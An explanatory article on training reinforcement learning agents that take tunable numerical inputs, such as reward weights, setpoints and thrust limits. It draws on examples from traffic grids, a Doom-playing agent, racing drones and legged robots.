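# Tuning a trained agent's behaviour with numerical inputs

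## How a number can steer a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives numerical rewards based on what happens, and adjusts its parameters to collect more reward. The trained program usually has one way of doing its task, so anyone who wants the task done faster or more gently has to change the rewards and train again. Alternatively, a program can be trained to take an extra number as input, which a user can then change to alter its behaviour. The number might set how much a collision counts against a simulated driver, how long a walking robot's steps should be, or what score a game-playing program should reach.

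A simulated car receives measurements several times a second, such as its speed and the distance to the car ahead, and a learned function turns them into steering and braking. This function is the policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step the simulator gives a reward, such as 1 point for every metre of progress and minus 50 for a collision. The return is the total reward over an episode, which here is one drive from start to finish. Many algorithms multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average return over many drives.

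Suppose the finished car follows other traffic too closely. The engineer raises the collision penalty, retrains the agent, checks the result, and repeats the process if it is still wrong. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this workflow "semi-blind" because the engineer tries a handful of reward functions and stops at the first tolerable one, which may be far from the best. The effect of each change is also hard to predict. For example, doubling a power plant controller's reward for power output does not necessarily double the output. When users change their minds about what they want, the engineer has to start over.

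One option is to train many policies in advance and switch between them. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a public transport system that weighs delays against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. Planners could compute in advance a set of policies that contains a best one for every price. But similar prices call for similar policies, and training each one separately means relearning what they share. A single policy with a control input avoids this repetition. A control input is a number given to the policy along with its observations to change its behaviour, and its current value is called the setting. The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, w)$, where $w$ is the setting or a list of settings, and changing $w$ does not change the network's parameters.

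### The training loop

Adding an input to a network does not make the network respond to it. During training the reward has to depend on the number, so that a policy which ignores it loses out. Källström and Heintz, in *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, set out the procedure in a simple form:

1. At the start of an episode, draw a setting at random from a chosen range.
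2. Append the setting to the observation, so that the network's input is $[s_1, \dots, s_M, w_1, \dots, w_N]$.
3. Let the policy act, and compute the reward for each step under the setting in force, as a weighted sum of the events that occurred.
4. Store the experience, and use batches of it to update the policy and the estimate of future reward.
5. Draw a new setting and repeat.

A collision may subtract 50 points in one episode and 5 in the next, and only the appended numbers distinguish the two cases. Because the events are separate from the weights, a designer can also rescore old experience under new settings, a technique known as relabelling.

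Källström and Heintz tried the loop on a toy traffic problem. An agent had to collect two items, one in each upper corner of an 8-by-8 grid, with a road of moving cars between them. It could take the long way round or cut across the road and risk being hit. Three penalties varied between episodes: 1 to 10 points for each time step, 0 to 20 for each step on the road, and 0 to 50 for each collision. After 20 million training steps, they ran the agent for 10,000 episodes at each of four settings.

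| Penalty per time step / road step / collision | Time steps taken | Steps on road | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 20 / 50 | 28.6 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 10 / 10 / 10 | 14.2 | 6.07 | 2.14 |
| 5 / 0 / 50 | 20.9 | 6.65 | 0.44 |
| 1 / 0 / 50 | 25.3 | 5.80 | 0.26 |

The same network produced behaviour ranging from an agent that never stepped onto the road to one that walked into cars to save time. Most pairs of the four settings differ in several penalties at once, so comparing them doesn't show which penalty changed the behaviour. The exceptions are the last two rows, which differ only in the time penalty, and the first and last rows, which differ only in the penalty for steps on the road. Without the road penalty, the agent went from almost never using the road to spending 5.80 steps on it per episode.

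In symbols, the loop looks for policy parameters $\phi$ that maximise

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid s, w)}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_w(s_t, a_t)\right]\right],$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which the designer draws settings and $r_w$ is the reward under setting $w$. The inner expectation is the ordinary expected return at one setting, and the outer one averages it over all settings. If the network were flexible enough, maximising the average would mean maximising the return at every setting separately. Real networks have to compromise, and the compromise favours whatever $p$ draws often. A setting that hardly ever comes up contributes almost nothing to $J$, and the policy can be poor there at almost no cost to the average. The average also gives partial credit to a policy that disregards $w$ and behaves in some middling way.

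### Universal value functions

Most of these training algorithms keep an estimate of the return still to come from each state, the value function $V(s)$, and use it to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. With a control input, this estimate must also depend on the input's setting. A gap in traffic that is worth taking when the penalty for a collision is 5 points is not worth taking when the penalty is 50, and an estimate that did not depend on the penalty would fall between the two correct values and be wrong in both cases.

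Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, proposed a single network $V(s, g; \theta)$ with parameters $\theta$ that takes both a state $s$ and a goal $g$. Their goals were mostly places to reach in a maze, but they allowed $g$ to describe any reward function, which a list of reward weights can do. The simplest design joins state and goal into one long input. Another passes each through its own network and combines the results at the end. Both designs have also been used for control inputs. Källström and Heintz use the first, while the truck-driving policy in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) encodes the observation and the weights separately and then merges them element by element.

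A universal value function is useful because it may give sensible answers for goals it was not trained on. Schaul and colleagues trained one on a random half of the possible goals in a small maze and tested it on the other half, and the policies it implied were of useful quality. In a harder test, they used a maze of four rooms, with training goals in three rooms and test goals in the fourth. The network generalised only a little, reaching a policy quality of about 24% on a scale where random movement scores 0% and optimal behaviour 100%. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) attributes this kind of generalisation to the network's ability to interpolate, which fits both results. This is a reason to train a control input on a wider range of settings than users will need, so that every request falls between settings the policy was trained on.

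When Schaul and colleagues trained the network on its own estimates of later states, as practical algorithms do, learning tended to become unstable, so they had to slow it down or restrict the network's form.

### Five kinds of control input

Control inputs differ in what the number alters during training, and this affects how far a user can rely on it.

A reward weight is the factor by which one part of the reward counts in the total, like the collision penalty in the traffic grid. If every part of the reward carries a weight, multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change the best behaviour, since only their ratios matter. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Sony, fixes the scale of the weights by adding a weighted sum of rewards for particular styles of play to a task reward that never changes.

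A setpoint is a desired value, and the reward penalises deviation from it. Capobianco and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid that takes a desired step length, from 0.3 to 0.65 metres, as an input. A setpoint is much easier to check than a weight, because a user who asks for half-metre steps can measure them, while a weight of 0.5 doesn't specify a particular outcome. Capobianco and colleagues also used a similar kind of input in a racing game, where two numbers set the size of the zone around an opponent's car in which the agent receives a penalty.

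When the number sets a physical limit, it changes the agent's body or world instead of its reward. For example, a designer might cap a simulated car's acceleration at a new random value each episode and give the policy that value as an input. The policy then learns to drive well within the cap. Unlike a reward, the cap guarantees that the car stays within the limit even if the policy has learned nothing, because the simulator enforces it.

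A risk level changes how training weighs uncertain outcomes without changing the rewards. At a neutral setting, the policy maximises the average return over all drives. It might instead maximise the average over the worst tenth of drives at a cautious setting.

A target return is a requested score. To build a policy that accepts one, designers usually train a network on recorded episodes, each labelled with the return it reached. The network learns to imitate the actions taken in episodes with a given label. At run time the user supplies the label, but the agent is not guaranteed to reach that score.

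### Why a weight can respond abruptly

Reward weights are the commonest control input, and they have a mathematical peculiarity that no amount of training removes. Suppose a car has just three possible behaviours, which score on progress and safety as follows: timid (2, 10), moderate (5, 5) and pushy (10, 2). The total reward is $w$ times progress plus $1 - w$ times safety, which gives

- timid: $2w + 10(1 - w) = 10 - 8w$
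- moderate: $5w + 5(1 - w) = 5$
- pushy: $10w + 2(1 - w) = 2 + 8w$

At $w = 0$ the timid behaviour has the highest total, 10 points. As $w$ rises, its total falls and the pushy behaviour's total climbs, until both have 6 points at $w = 0.5$. The moderate behaviour has 5 points throughout, so it never has the highest total. As $w$ increases from 0, the agent's behaviour therefore stays the same until 0.5, where progress jumps from 2 to 10 and safety drops from 10 to 2.

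If the moderate behaviour now scores (7, 7), its total is 7 at every weight. That is higher than the timid behaviour's total when $w$ is above 0.375, and higher than the pushy one's when $w$ is below 0.625. The response curve, which shows the measured behaviour as one setting varies and the rest stay fixed, gains a middle step but still moves in jumps.

In both versions all three behaviours lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which improving on one objective means doing worse on another. The moderate driver at (5, 5) is safer than the pushy one and quicker than the timid one, and a passenger could reasonably prefer it. But maximising a weighted sum can only select outcomes on the outward bulge of the front. On a plot of progress against safety, (7, 7) is on that bulge because it lies above the straight line between the other two outcomes, while (5, 5) lies below the line, so no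 weights select it. Roijers and colleagues make the same point with a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may want the mixed site to please different clients, but no pair of mineral prices makes it the best choice.

Randomising between policies partly solves this problem. If the car flips a coin before each drive and is timid on heads and pushy on tails, it averages (6, 6), which beats (5, 5) on both objectives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front when policies may randomise in this way, but can miss parts of it when policies must be deterministic. However, the weight still doesn't let a user choose the mixture. At $w = 0.5$ every mixture of timid and pushy earns the same 6 points, and at a slightly higher or lower weight the best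 policy is purely one or the other. A passenger who wanted moderate driving would also probably be unhappy with a car that drives recklessly half the time.

Such jumps also occur outside toy examples with three options. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the optimal policy from one to the other. According to the textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization*, evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced outcomes even when the front bulges outward everywhere. Networks can also approximate a front less well when there are large gaps between neighbouring outcomes. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation test problems, objectives with sharp thresholds produced such gaps, and policies that took a smooth weight as input approximated those fronts worse and with more variance.

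A designer can replace the weighted sum with, for example, a rule that takes an ideal point, here (10, 10), multiplies each shortfall from it by its weight, and picks the behaviour whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. At $w = 0.5$ the largest weighted shortfall is 4 for the timid and pushy drivers and 2.5 for the moderate (5, 5) driver, so the rule picks the moderate driver, as it does for any $w$ between about 0.385 and 0.615. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use a smoothed version of this rule. They prove that each setting then has exactly one best outcome and that the outcome moves continuously with the setting, provided no weight goes to zero. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions and policies that may randomise; for deep networks they offer only experiments. Ordinary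 algorithms depend on being able to work out a weighted sum step by step as rewards arrive, whereas the largest shortfall is known only for the return as a whole, which is a good part of why weighted sums remain the default.

### When a control input can be said to work

A policy can score highly on the usual measures while ignoring its control input. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by comparing an agent that received reward weights with two that did not, in Tetris, Snake and a multiplayer battle arena. One standard measure is hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that an agent's results match or beat. In the battle arena, an agent without weight input scored 1.33, while the adjustable agent scored 0.37. An agent without weight input also scored higher in Snake.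 Hypervolume reflects how good the outcomes are and how widely they spread, but it does not measure whether users get the outcome they ask for.

The most basic test is whether raising the weight on an objective also raises the return on that objective. De las Heras Molins and colleagues ran the adjustable agent at 30 evenly spaced combinations of weights and computed the rank correlation between weight and return for each objective. This is 1 if the two always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. In Tetris the three values were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.70. In the battle arena, the weight on destroying towers was almost uncorrelated with its return, at 0.06. An average over objectives would have hidden the result in Snake, where the correlation for the corpse objective was −0.66, meaning that the agent tended to achieve less of it as its weight rose. The researchers suspect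 a fault in the reward design.

Behaviour can change in the right direction without changing smoothly. In the three-driver example with the moderate score at (5, 5), thirty evenly spaced settings of $w$ give a rank correlation of about 0.87 between the weight and progress, even though progress changes only in a single jump. Finding jumps, and plateaus where changing the number further has no effect, requires plotting the response curve at closely spaced settings. De las Heras Molins and colleagues plotted such curves and found that several objectives levelled off past a certain weight.

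A user would also like each number to change only one behaviour. In the traffic grid, raising the time penalty from 1 to 5 cut the journey from 25.3 steps to 20.9, but collisions rose from 0.26 to 0.44 per episode although their penalty stayed at 50. No training method would remove this side effect, because a hurried route crosses more traffic. The practical response is to measure how each setting affects every behaviour of interest, at several values of the other settings. This is harder when the weights must add up to 1, because changing one weight changes at least one other.

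Adjustable agents can also do worse at the main task, for two reasons. The first is that strong settings sacrifice task performance by design. In a one-step example in *IncentRL* (2026), an agent chooses between an action that conforms to a stated preference and earns nothing and one that violates it and earns 1. When the weight on the preference passes 0.72, the task reward drops straight from 1 to 0. The second reason is that one network has to learn many behaviours. Källström and Heintz measured this effect by comparing their adjustable agent with specialists trained at a single setting. At the 5 / 0 / 50 setting, the specialist had 0.26 collisions per episode after 10 million training steps, while the adjustable agent had 0.66 after the same training and 0.44 after twice as much. At the 10 / 10 / 10 setting, the specialist did worse than the adjustable agent because it had got stuck during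 training on taking a longer route, so a specialist's performance is a useful comparison but not an upper bound.

Behaviour outside the training range needs to be tested separately. The training range consists of the settings, and combinations of settings, that the policy met during training, but a network will return an action for any number, with no warning that the number is outside that range. If training varied two settings one at a time, their combination may be unfamiliar even though each setting is familiar. The real range can also be narrower than the one the designer specified. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a hopping robot that falls over within a few dozen steps, after which a form of relabelling replaces every trade-off requested in the episode with the narrow one the robot achieved. Changing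 a setting halfway through an episode can also be a departure from training, which usually holds it fixed throughout. De las Heras Molins and colleagues tried this in a game of Tetris, moving all the weight onto rotating pieces at step 500 of 1,000, and after a short lag the agent rotated them far more often. A familiar setting in an unfamiliar situation, such as a new road or a new opponent, is out of distribution too, so a response curve measured on the training roads may not hold there.

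## A Doom player whose priorities could be changed after training

*Learning to Act by Predicting the Future* (Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2016) describes an early agent with adjustable priorities, which played the first-person shooter Doom. The agent took three weights as input, one each for ammunition, health and kills, and changing the weights after training changed its behaviour. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which Koltun also co-wrote, cites this work when describing the adjustable driving styles of its traffic simulator, Gigaflow.

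In the main test, the agent moved through a maze where monsters kept appearing and shooting fireballs at it. It could pick up health kits and ammunition. Its inputs were a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels and its current ammunition, health and number of kills. About nine times a second, it chose one of 256 combinations of eight basic moves, such as turning left, running and shooting. An episode ended after one minute of game time or when the agent's health ran out.

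### Predicting measurements instead of reward

Instead of estimating total future reward, as an ordinary value function does, Dosovitskiy and Koltun's method, direct future prediction, estimates how much each measurement will change after each possible action. The network makes these predictions for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps ahead, and the last of these is 3.66 seconds away. If $m_t$ is the list of measurements at step $t$ and $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$ are the numbers of steps ahead, the network tries to predict

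$$f = (m_{t+\tau_1} - m_t,\ \dots,\ m_{t+\tau_n} - m_t).$$

The agent then scores each action by multiplying every predicted change by a weight and adding up the results. The list of weights is the goal vector $g$. With $o_t$ for the observation and $F$ for the network with parameters $\theta$, the agent takes the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_a\ g^\top F(o_t, a, g; \theta).$$

In the Doom experiments, the user chose only the three weights for ammunition, health and kills. The factors for the time steps were fixed at 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for predictions 8, 16 and 32 steps ahead, and at zero for shorter ones. The researchers divided ammunition by 7.5 and health by 30 to bring the measurements to similar scales. At their standard goal of (0.5, 0.5, 1), one kill therefore counted as much as 15 units of ammunition or 60 points of health.

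The slides for Dosovitskiy and Koltun's conference talk, *Learning to act by predicting the future* (2017), give a simplified example with one prediction for each of five actions. The first column of scores below uses the goal vector from the slides, and the other two use different vectors with the same predictions.

| Predicted change in ammunition, health, kills | Score at (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Score at (0.5, 0, 1) | Score at (−1, 0, 0) |
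|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | **3** | 2 | −2 |
| 1, −3, 2 | 1 | **2.5** | −1 |
| −2, 0, 0 | −1 | −1 | **2** |
| 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |

With the standard goal, the agent takes the first action, which gains some of everything. If the user sets the weight on health to zero, the agent takes the second action, because the health it loses no longer counts. A goal of (−1, 0, 0) rewards only the loss of ammunition, so the agent takes the third action.

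To train the network, the researchers let the agent play, recorded how the measurements changed after each action, and adjusted the parameters to reduce the squared error of the predictions. Because the targets are these recorded changes, the network never learns from its own estimates. Learning from such estimates made training unstable for Schaul and colleagues.

The goal vector appears twice in the formula because it is also an input to the network. What happens over the next 32 steps depends on the agent's actions, which depend on its goal. Walking towards a monster may lead to a kill if the agent then shoots, but only to a loss of health if it doesn't. The table above holds the predictions fixed, but in the real agent a change of goal should also change the predictions. The network can learn how they change only if the goal varies during training.

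### Training with fixed and random goals

Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained three agents to test this. The first always had the standard goal of (0.5, 0.5, 1). The second received a new goal vector each episode, with every weight drawn at random between 0 and 1. The third also received random goals, but with weights between −1 and 1, so in some episodes it had to avoid kills or lose health. They then tested the agents on five goals. Each cell below gives the average ammunition, health and kills at the end of an episode.

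| Goal in training | Tested at (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Tested at (0, 0, 1) | Tested at (1, 1, −1) | Tested at (−1, 0, 0) | Tested at (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 83.4 / 97.0 / 33.6 | 0.3 / −3.7 / 11.5 | 28.6 / −2.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 / −8.3 / 1.7 | 0.7 / 2.7 / 2.6 |
| Random weights, 0 to 1 | 92.3 / 96.9 / 31.5 | 4.3 / 30.0 / 20.6 | 22.1 / 4.4 / 0.2 | 1.9 / −7.5 / 1.2 | 9.0 / 77.8 / 6.6 |
| Random weights, −1 to 1 | 49.3 / 94.3 / 28.9 | 21.8 / 70.9 / 24.6 | 89.4 / 83.6 / 0.0 | 0.9 / −8.6 / 1.7 | 3.0 / 69.6 / 7.9 |

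Health can end below zero because the last hit may take more than the agent has left, so an average near zero means the agent usually died.

Training on random weights only slightly reduced performance at the standard goal. The agent trained on weights from 0 to 1 made 6% fewer kills than the specialist, and the one trained on weights from −1 to 1 made 14% fewer. The wider range gives the agent less practice at any one kind of goal. Each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, so all three are positive in only one episode in eight.

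The benefit of training on random goals appears when the goal changes. With all the weight on health, the fixed-goal agent ended with 2.7 points of health on average, while the two agents trained on random goals ended with 77.8 and 69.6. The fixed-goal agent's experience came entirely from episodes in which it pursued the standard goal, so it predicted poorly what would happen under another one. It had also never seen its goal input change. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

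The goal (1, 1, −1) rewards ammunition and health but penalises kills. All three agents made almost no kills, so that number alone does not show whether an agent followed the whole goal. Only the agent trained on negative weights also survived, with 83.6 points of health. The agent trained on weights from 0 to 1 ended with 4.4, although it could look after its health when that was its only goal. Only the weight on kills was outside its training range, but that was enough to spoil its results on both ammunition and health.

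An unfamiliar weight doesn't always cause a failure, though. All three agents used up their ammunition when the goal was (−1, 0, 0), including the two that had never trained with a negative weight. This goal is easy because firing reduces ammunition whatever the agent does next, so predictions learned under other goals still hold.

Putting all the weight on kills or health unexpectedly lowered that measurement. At (0, 0, 1), where only kills count, every agent made fewer kills than at the standard goal, and the fixed-goal agent fell from 33.6 to 11.5. Similarly, every agent ended with less health when health was its only goal. A likely reason is that the weights apply to changes over the next few seconds, whereas the table reports totals after a minute. An agent that ignores health and ammunition can make an immediate kill but then die or run out of bullets, which prevents later kills. The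 weights on health and ammunition partly account for kills beyond the 3.66 seconds that the network predicts. A user who wanted as many kills as possible would therefore have to find good weights by experiment rather than put all the weight on kills.

The experiment shows that the goal vector had large effects and that the training range mattered, but five test goals are too few to show whether behaviour changed smoothly between them.

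### Changing the goal during play

Dosovitskiy and Koltun kept the goal vector fixed throughout each training episode. In *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks*, Ellefsen and Torresen (2019) took Dosovitskiy and Koltun's published agent, trained on weights from −1 to 1, and changed its goal during play. They left the prediction network unchanged and added a small second network that set the three weights from the agent's current ammunition, health and kills. They found this network by evolutionary search, keeping the candidates that scored best and randomly altering them.

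In the original maze, adjusting the goal during play brought no significant benefit. The agent killed monsters quickly and took little damage, so its three aims rarely conflicted. Ellefsen and Torresen then made the game harder by doubling the monsters' health, starting the agent with 10% health and no ammunition, and deducting 100 points for dying. The standard goal now made the agent too aggressive, and it often died. A simple rule that switched to (0, 1, −1) whenever health fell below 50% did better, and the evolved network did better still. The network put more weight on collecting ammunition when the agent had little, and more on attacking once it had some.

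In a third version, which had no ammunition, the evolved network beat even a constant goal of (1, 1, −1). The network still put a positive weight on ammunition except when health was very low. Ellefsen and Torresen suggest that this kept the agent moving towards objects that looked a little like ammunition, and so away from danger.

These results show that the agent could respond to a new goal mid-episode. They are weaker evidence that changing the goal during play is better than choosing one good goal at the start. Ellefsen and Torresen compared the evolved network only with hand-picked vectors and one hand-written rule, so part of its advantage may come from better goal weights rather than from changing them during play.

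### How much the separate predictions helped

The Doom agent was also a strong player for its time, winning one of the two tracks of a 2016 competition in which programs fought each other on maps they had not seen before. *ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018), written by the organisers, reports that it scored 256 (kills minus suicides) against 164 for the runner-up. Its designers had programmed its choice of weapon by hand, and it learned the rest of its behaviour. The same program came third in 2017, and none of the programs could compete with good human players in either year.

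Dosovitskiy and Koltun credited part of this success to predicting several measurements. In a version of the maze with varied wall textures, an agent that predicted all three made 22.6 kills, while one that predicted only kills made 10.3. They also reported that their agent made 33.5 kills in the original maze, compared with 5.6 for A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

*TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018), a later study which both of them co-wrote, weakened these claims. A simplified agent that predicted a single reward made 35.9 kills, and A3C reached 22.1 when it looked further ahead before each update and received the measurements as input. Separate predictions were therefore not necessary for a high score. The agent that predicted only kills may have done badly because it had lost all information about the value of health and ammunition. Separate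 predictions do make it simple to change priorities later, since the agent can score the same kinds of prediction under any weights the user chooses.

Agents also did worse in unfamiliar surroundings, even when the goal was familiar. An agent trained in the original maze made 33.6 kills there, but only 3.9 when Dosovitskiy and Koltun changed the wall textures. An agent trained in 90 differently textured copies of the maze made 22.6 kills in copies with textures it had not seen in training.

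### Goals the agent could not be given

Users can only set goals that can be written in terms of the measurements. A user could ask the Doom agent to save ammunition or avoid kills, but not to explore the whole maze or stay out of the monsters' sight, because the network made no predictions about either. The user might find a combination of the three weights that happens to encourage exploration, but controlling it reliably would require retraining the network to predict a fourth measurement.

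The goal also can't refer directly to anything beyond the last prediction. Predicting further ahead doesn't always help. Amiranashvili and colleagues found that their simplified agent got worse when its horizon went past 32 steps, probably because longer sums of rewards are noisier. Even with a short horizon, the simplified agent matched a method without a fixed horizon in a maze where a human player needed 44 steps on average to get from one health kit to the next. Designers can also let the user choose which time steps matter. *Neural Online Graph Exploration* (2020) uses direct future prediction to plan routes through unknown networks of paths, with a goal vector that weights nearer and more distant predictions according to the time remaining.

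Successor features, a related method, have similar limits. The method predicts the total future amount of each of several features, such as items collected, then multiplies these totals by a list of weights to get the value of an action under a new reward. A designer can therefore evaluate an existing policy on any reward that is a weighted sum of the features, as *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes the method as one of the most popular for giving agents new tasks without further training, but the method still approximates the reward by a weighted sum.

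Unfamiliar weights also remain difficult. *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators* (2023) tested agents on weights such as (−1, 1, −1, −1), far from any they had trained on. Two designs predicted rewards about equally well on the training tasks, but one was much less accurate on the new tasks, so training results would not have revealed the problem.

Some newer systems learn their features from data, so nobody has to choose measurements by hand. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) notes that such a system can often find the weights for a new task by simple regression on examples of the desired reward. This makes more goals possible, but a learned feature may not correspond to anything as recognisable as health or ammunition, so a user may no longer be able to set the weights by hand.

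## Robots told how fast to move and how much risk to take

Control inputs also work on physical machines. Bauersfeld, Kaufmann and Scaramuzza (2022), in *User-Conditioned Neural Control Policies for Mobile Robotics*, trained a policy to fly a four-propeller drone through a series of gates as fast as possible. The user could adjust how aggressively the drone flew by limiting its thrust, or choose where its camera pointed. The policy learned entirely in simulation and then flew a real drone at up to 60 km/h.

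The thrust setting is a multiple of the drone's weight. A drone needs thrust equal to its weight to hover, and this one could produce 4.5 times its weight. The extra thrust is available for accelerating and turning. Bauersfeld and colleagues tested 14 evenly spaced settings between 1.6 and 4.5, enough to trace a response curve. For comparison, they trained a specialist policy for each setting.

At each step, the policy earned reward for progress towards the next gate and for pointing the camera correctly. It lost 5 points for crashing. It also lost points for requesting more thrust than the user's limit, and this penalty grew exponentially with the excess. The policy could therefore exceed the limit and had to learn to stay within it.

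### Ways of feeding in the number

The simplest method is concatenation, which appends the setting to the observation. If $o$ is the observation and $\zeta$ is the setting, the network's first layer computes $Wo + u\zeta + b$, where $W$, $u$ and $b$ are learned. Changing $\zeta$ therefore shifts each unit's input by the same amount whatever the drone observes. Later layers can turn this shift into a more complicated response, but they have to learn how.

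A multihead network has a separate output layer for each setting and switches between them. An earlier remote-controlled car used this design to turn left, go straight or turn right at junctions. The design suits a short list of options, but a designer has to divide a continuous quantity such as thrust into steps before using it.

FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation, uses the setting to scale and shift activations inside the network. Researchers developed it for answering questions about images, and some driving policies now use it too. It replaces each activation $h_i$ with

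$$h_i' = \gamma_i(\zeta)\,h_i + \beta_i(\zeta),$$

where training determines how the scale $\gamma_i$ and the shift $\beta_i$ depend on the setting. If an activation measured how far the drone had drifted off its line, for example, FiLM could double its effect at one setting and halve it at another. Bauersfeld and colleagues also tried an augmented version, which combines FiLM with concatenation.

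They compared the designs in simulation on the most complex of their three tracks. The table shows how much slower each design was than the specialists.

| Design | Average extra lap time | Extra lap time at worst setting | Finished a lap at thrust ratio 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, continuous setting | 2.63% | 3.52% | No |
| Concatenation, setting in steps | 3.25% | 5.98% | No |
| Multihead, setting in steps | 3.23% | 4.23% | No |
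| FiLM, continuous setting | 2.80% | 3.64% | Yes |
| Augmented FiLM, continuous setting | 0.54% | 1.62% | Yes |
| Augmented FiLM, setting in steps | 3.82% | 4.69% | No |

Plain FiLM was no faster than concatenation, but it could fly at the lowest thrust, where four of the six designs crashed into the ground. Dividing the setting into steps made both concatenation and augmented FiLM slower. A likely reason is that each step had its own input, so the network had no indication that neighbouring steps were similar.

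The figure of 0.54% comes from the best of three training runs. Averaged over three runs with the network size the researchers eventually chose, the augmented design was 2.09% slower than the specialists. Some of the differences between designs in the table may therefore be due to chance. In real flights on the same track, the augmented design was 1.91% slower than the specialists on average and 6.98% slower at its worst setting. Concatenation was 4.52% slower on average and 10.43% slower at worst.

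On a simpler square track, the adjustable policy was 4.6% faster than the specialists in simulation. Bauersfeld and colleagues suggest that it was faster because it combined experience from different thrust settings.

Lap times from flights on the two simpler tracks show how the effect of the setting depended on the task.

| Thrust ratio | Figure-of-eight lap (seconds) | Square lap (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
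| 4.5 | 2.93 | 3.22 |
| 3.6 | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| 2.7 | 3.50 | 3.27 |
| 1.8 | 4.59 | 4.31 |

On the square track, lowering the limit from 4.5 to 2.7 added only 0.05 seconds to the lap, but lowering it further to 1.8 added more than a second. On the figure of eight, every reduction slowed the drone noticeably, so what a user had learned about the setting on one track would not have applied to the other.

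The policy's speed rose and fell at similar places on the track at every thrust setting. Bauersfeld and colleagues think this is why FiLM worked well, since a continuous change in the network could turn one way of flying into another. When the input was the camera's direction, the same design kept the drone's heading close to the requested angle across the whole range, with no visible effect on lap times.

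### Widening the range of speeds during training

Policies for legged robots commonly take a speed as their control input. An operator sends a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, and the policy moves the joints to match them. The speed is a setpoint, so the reward depends on how closely the robot follows it. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, use a reward of

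$$r = \exp\{-(v_{\text{cmd}} - v)^2\},$$

where $v_{\text{cmd}}$ is the commanded velocity and $v$ is the robot's actual velocity, in metres per second. A perfect match earns 1.

This reward makes it hard to start training with fast commands. Suppose a robot that can barely walk is told to move at 1 m/s. It earns 0.37 for standing still and 0.78 for moving at 0.5 m/s, so a clumsy step forward clearly raises its reward. If the command is 6 m/s, it earns about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ for standing still and $10^{-11}$ for moving at 1 m/s. Both are practically zero, so the robot gains almost nothing by starting to move.

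*Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (Margolis, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes training the Mini Cheetah, a 9 kg four-legged robot, to follow velocity commands. The policy could learn to follow random commands between −1 and 1 m/s. When training began with the full range of −4 to 4 m/s, along with fast turns, the robot only jittered in place.

To solve this, they began with slow commands and added faster ones as the robot improved. They divided the combinations of forward speed and turning rate into a grid, with cells 0.5 m/s by 0.5 radians per second. Whenever the robot followed a command well enough, they added the neighbouring cells to the training range. Researchers call this gradual increase in difficulty a curriculum.

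The grid tracks combinations because a robot can't always run and turn fast at once. Turning at rate $\omega$ while running at speed $v$ requires a sideways acceleration of $v\omega$, and friction with the ground can provide at most $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With $\mu = 1$, a robot running at 2 m/s can turn at up to 4.9 radians per second, but one running at 6 m/s can turn at only 1.6. Margolis and colleagues also tried widening the two ranges independently, which produced many impossible commands. The resulting policy could follow a smaller set of speeds and turns than the one trained with the grid.

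More recent robots use different rules for widening the range. Training for *S-Cheetah* (2026), a four-legged robot with a flexible spine, starts with 10% of the full range. The ranges for speed and turning grow separately, and the turning command arrives after a delay so that the robot can reach a steady speed first. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) devotes 20% of commands to combinations that independent random draws would seldom produce, in which forward speed, sideways speed and turning are all at their limits.

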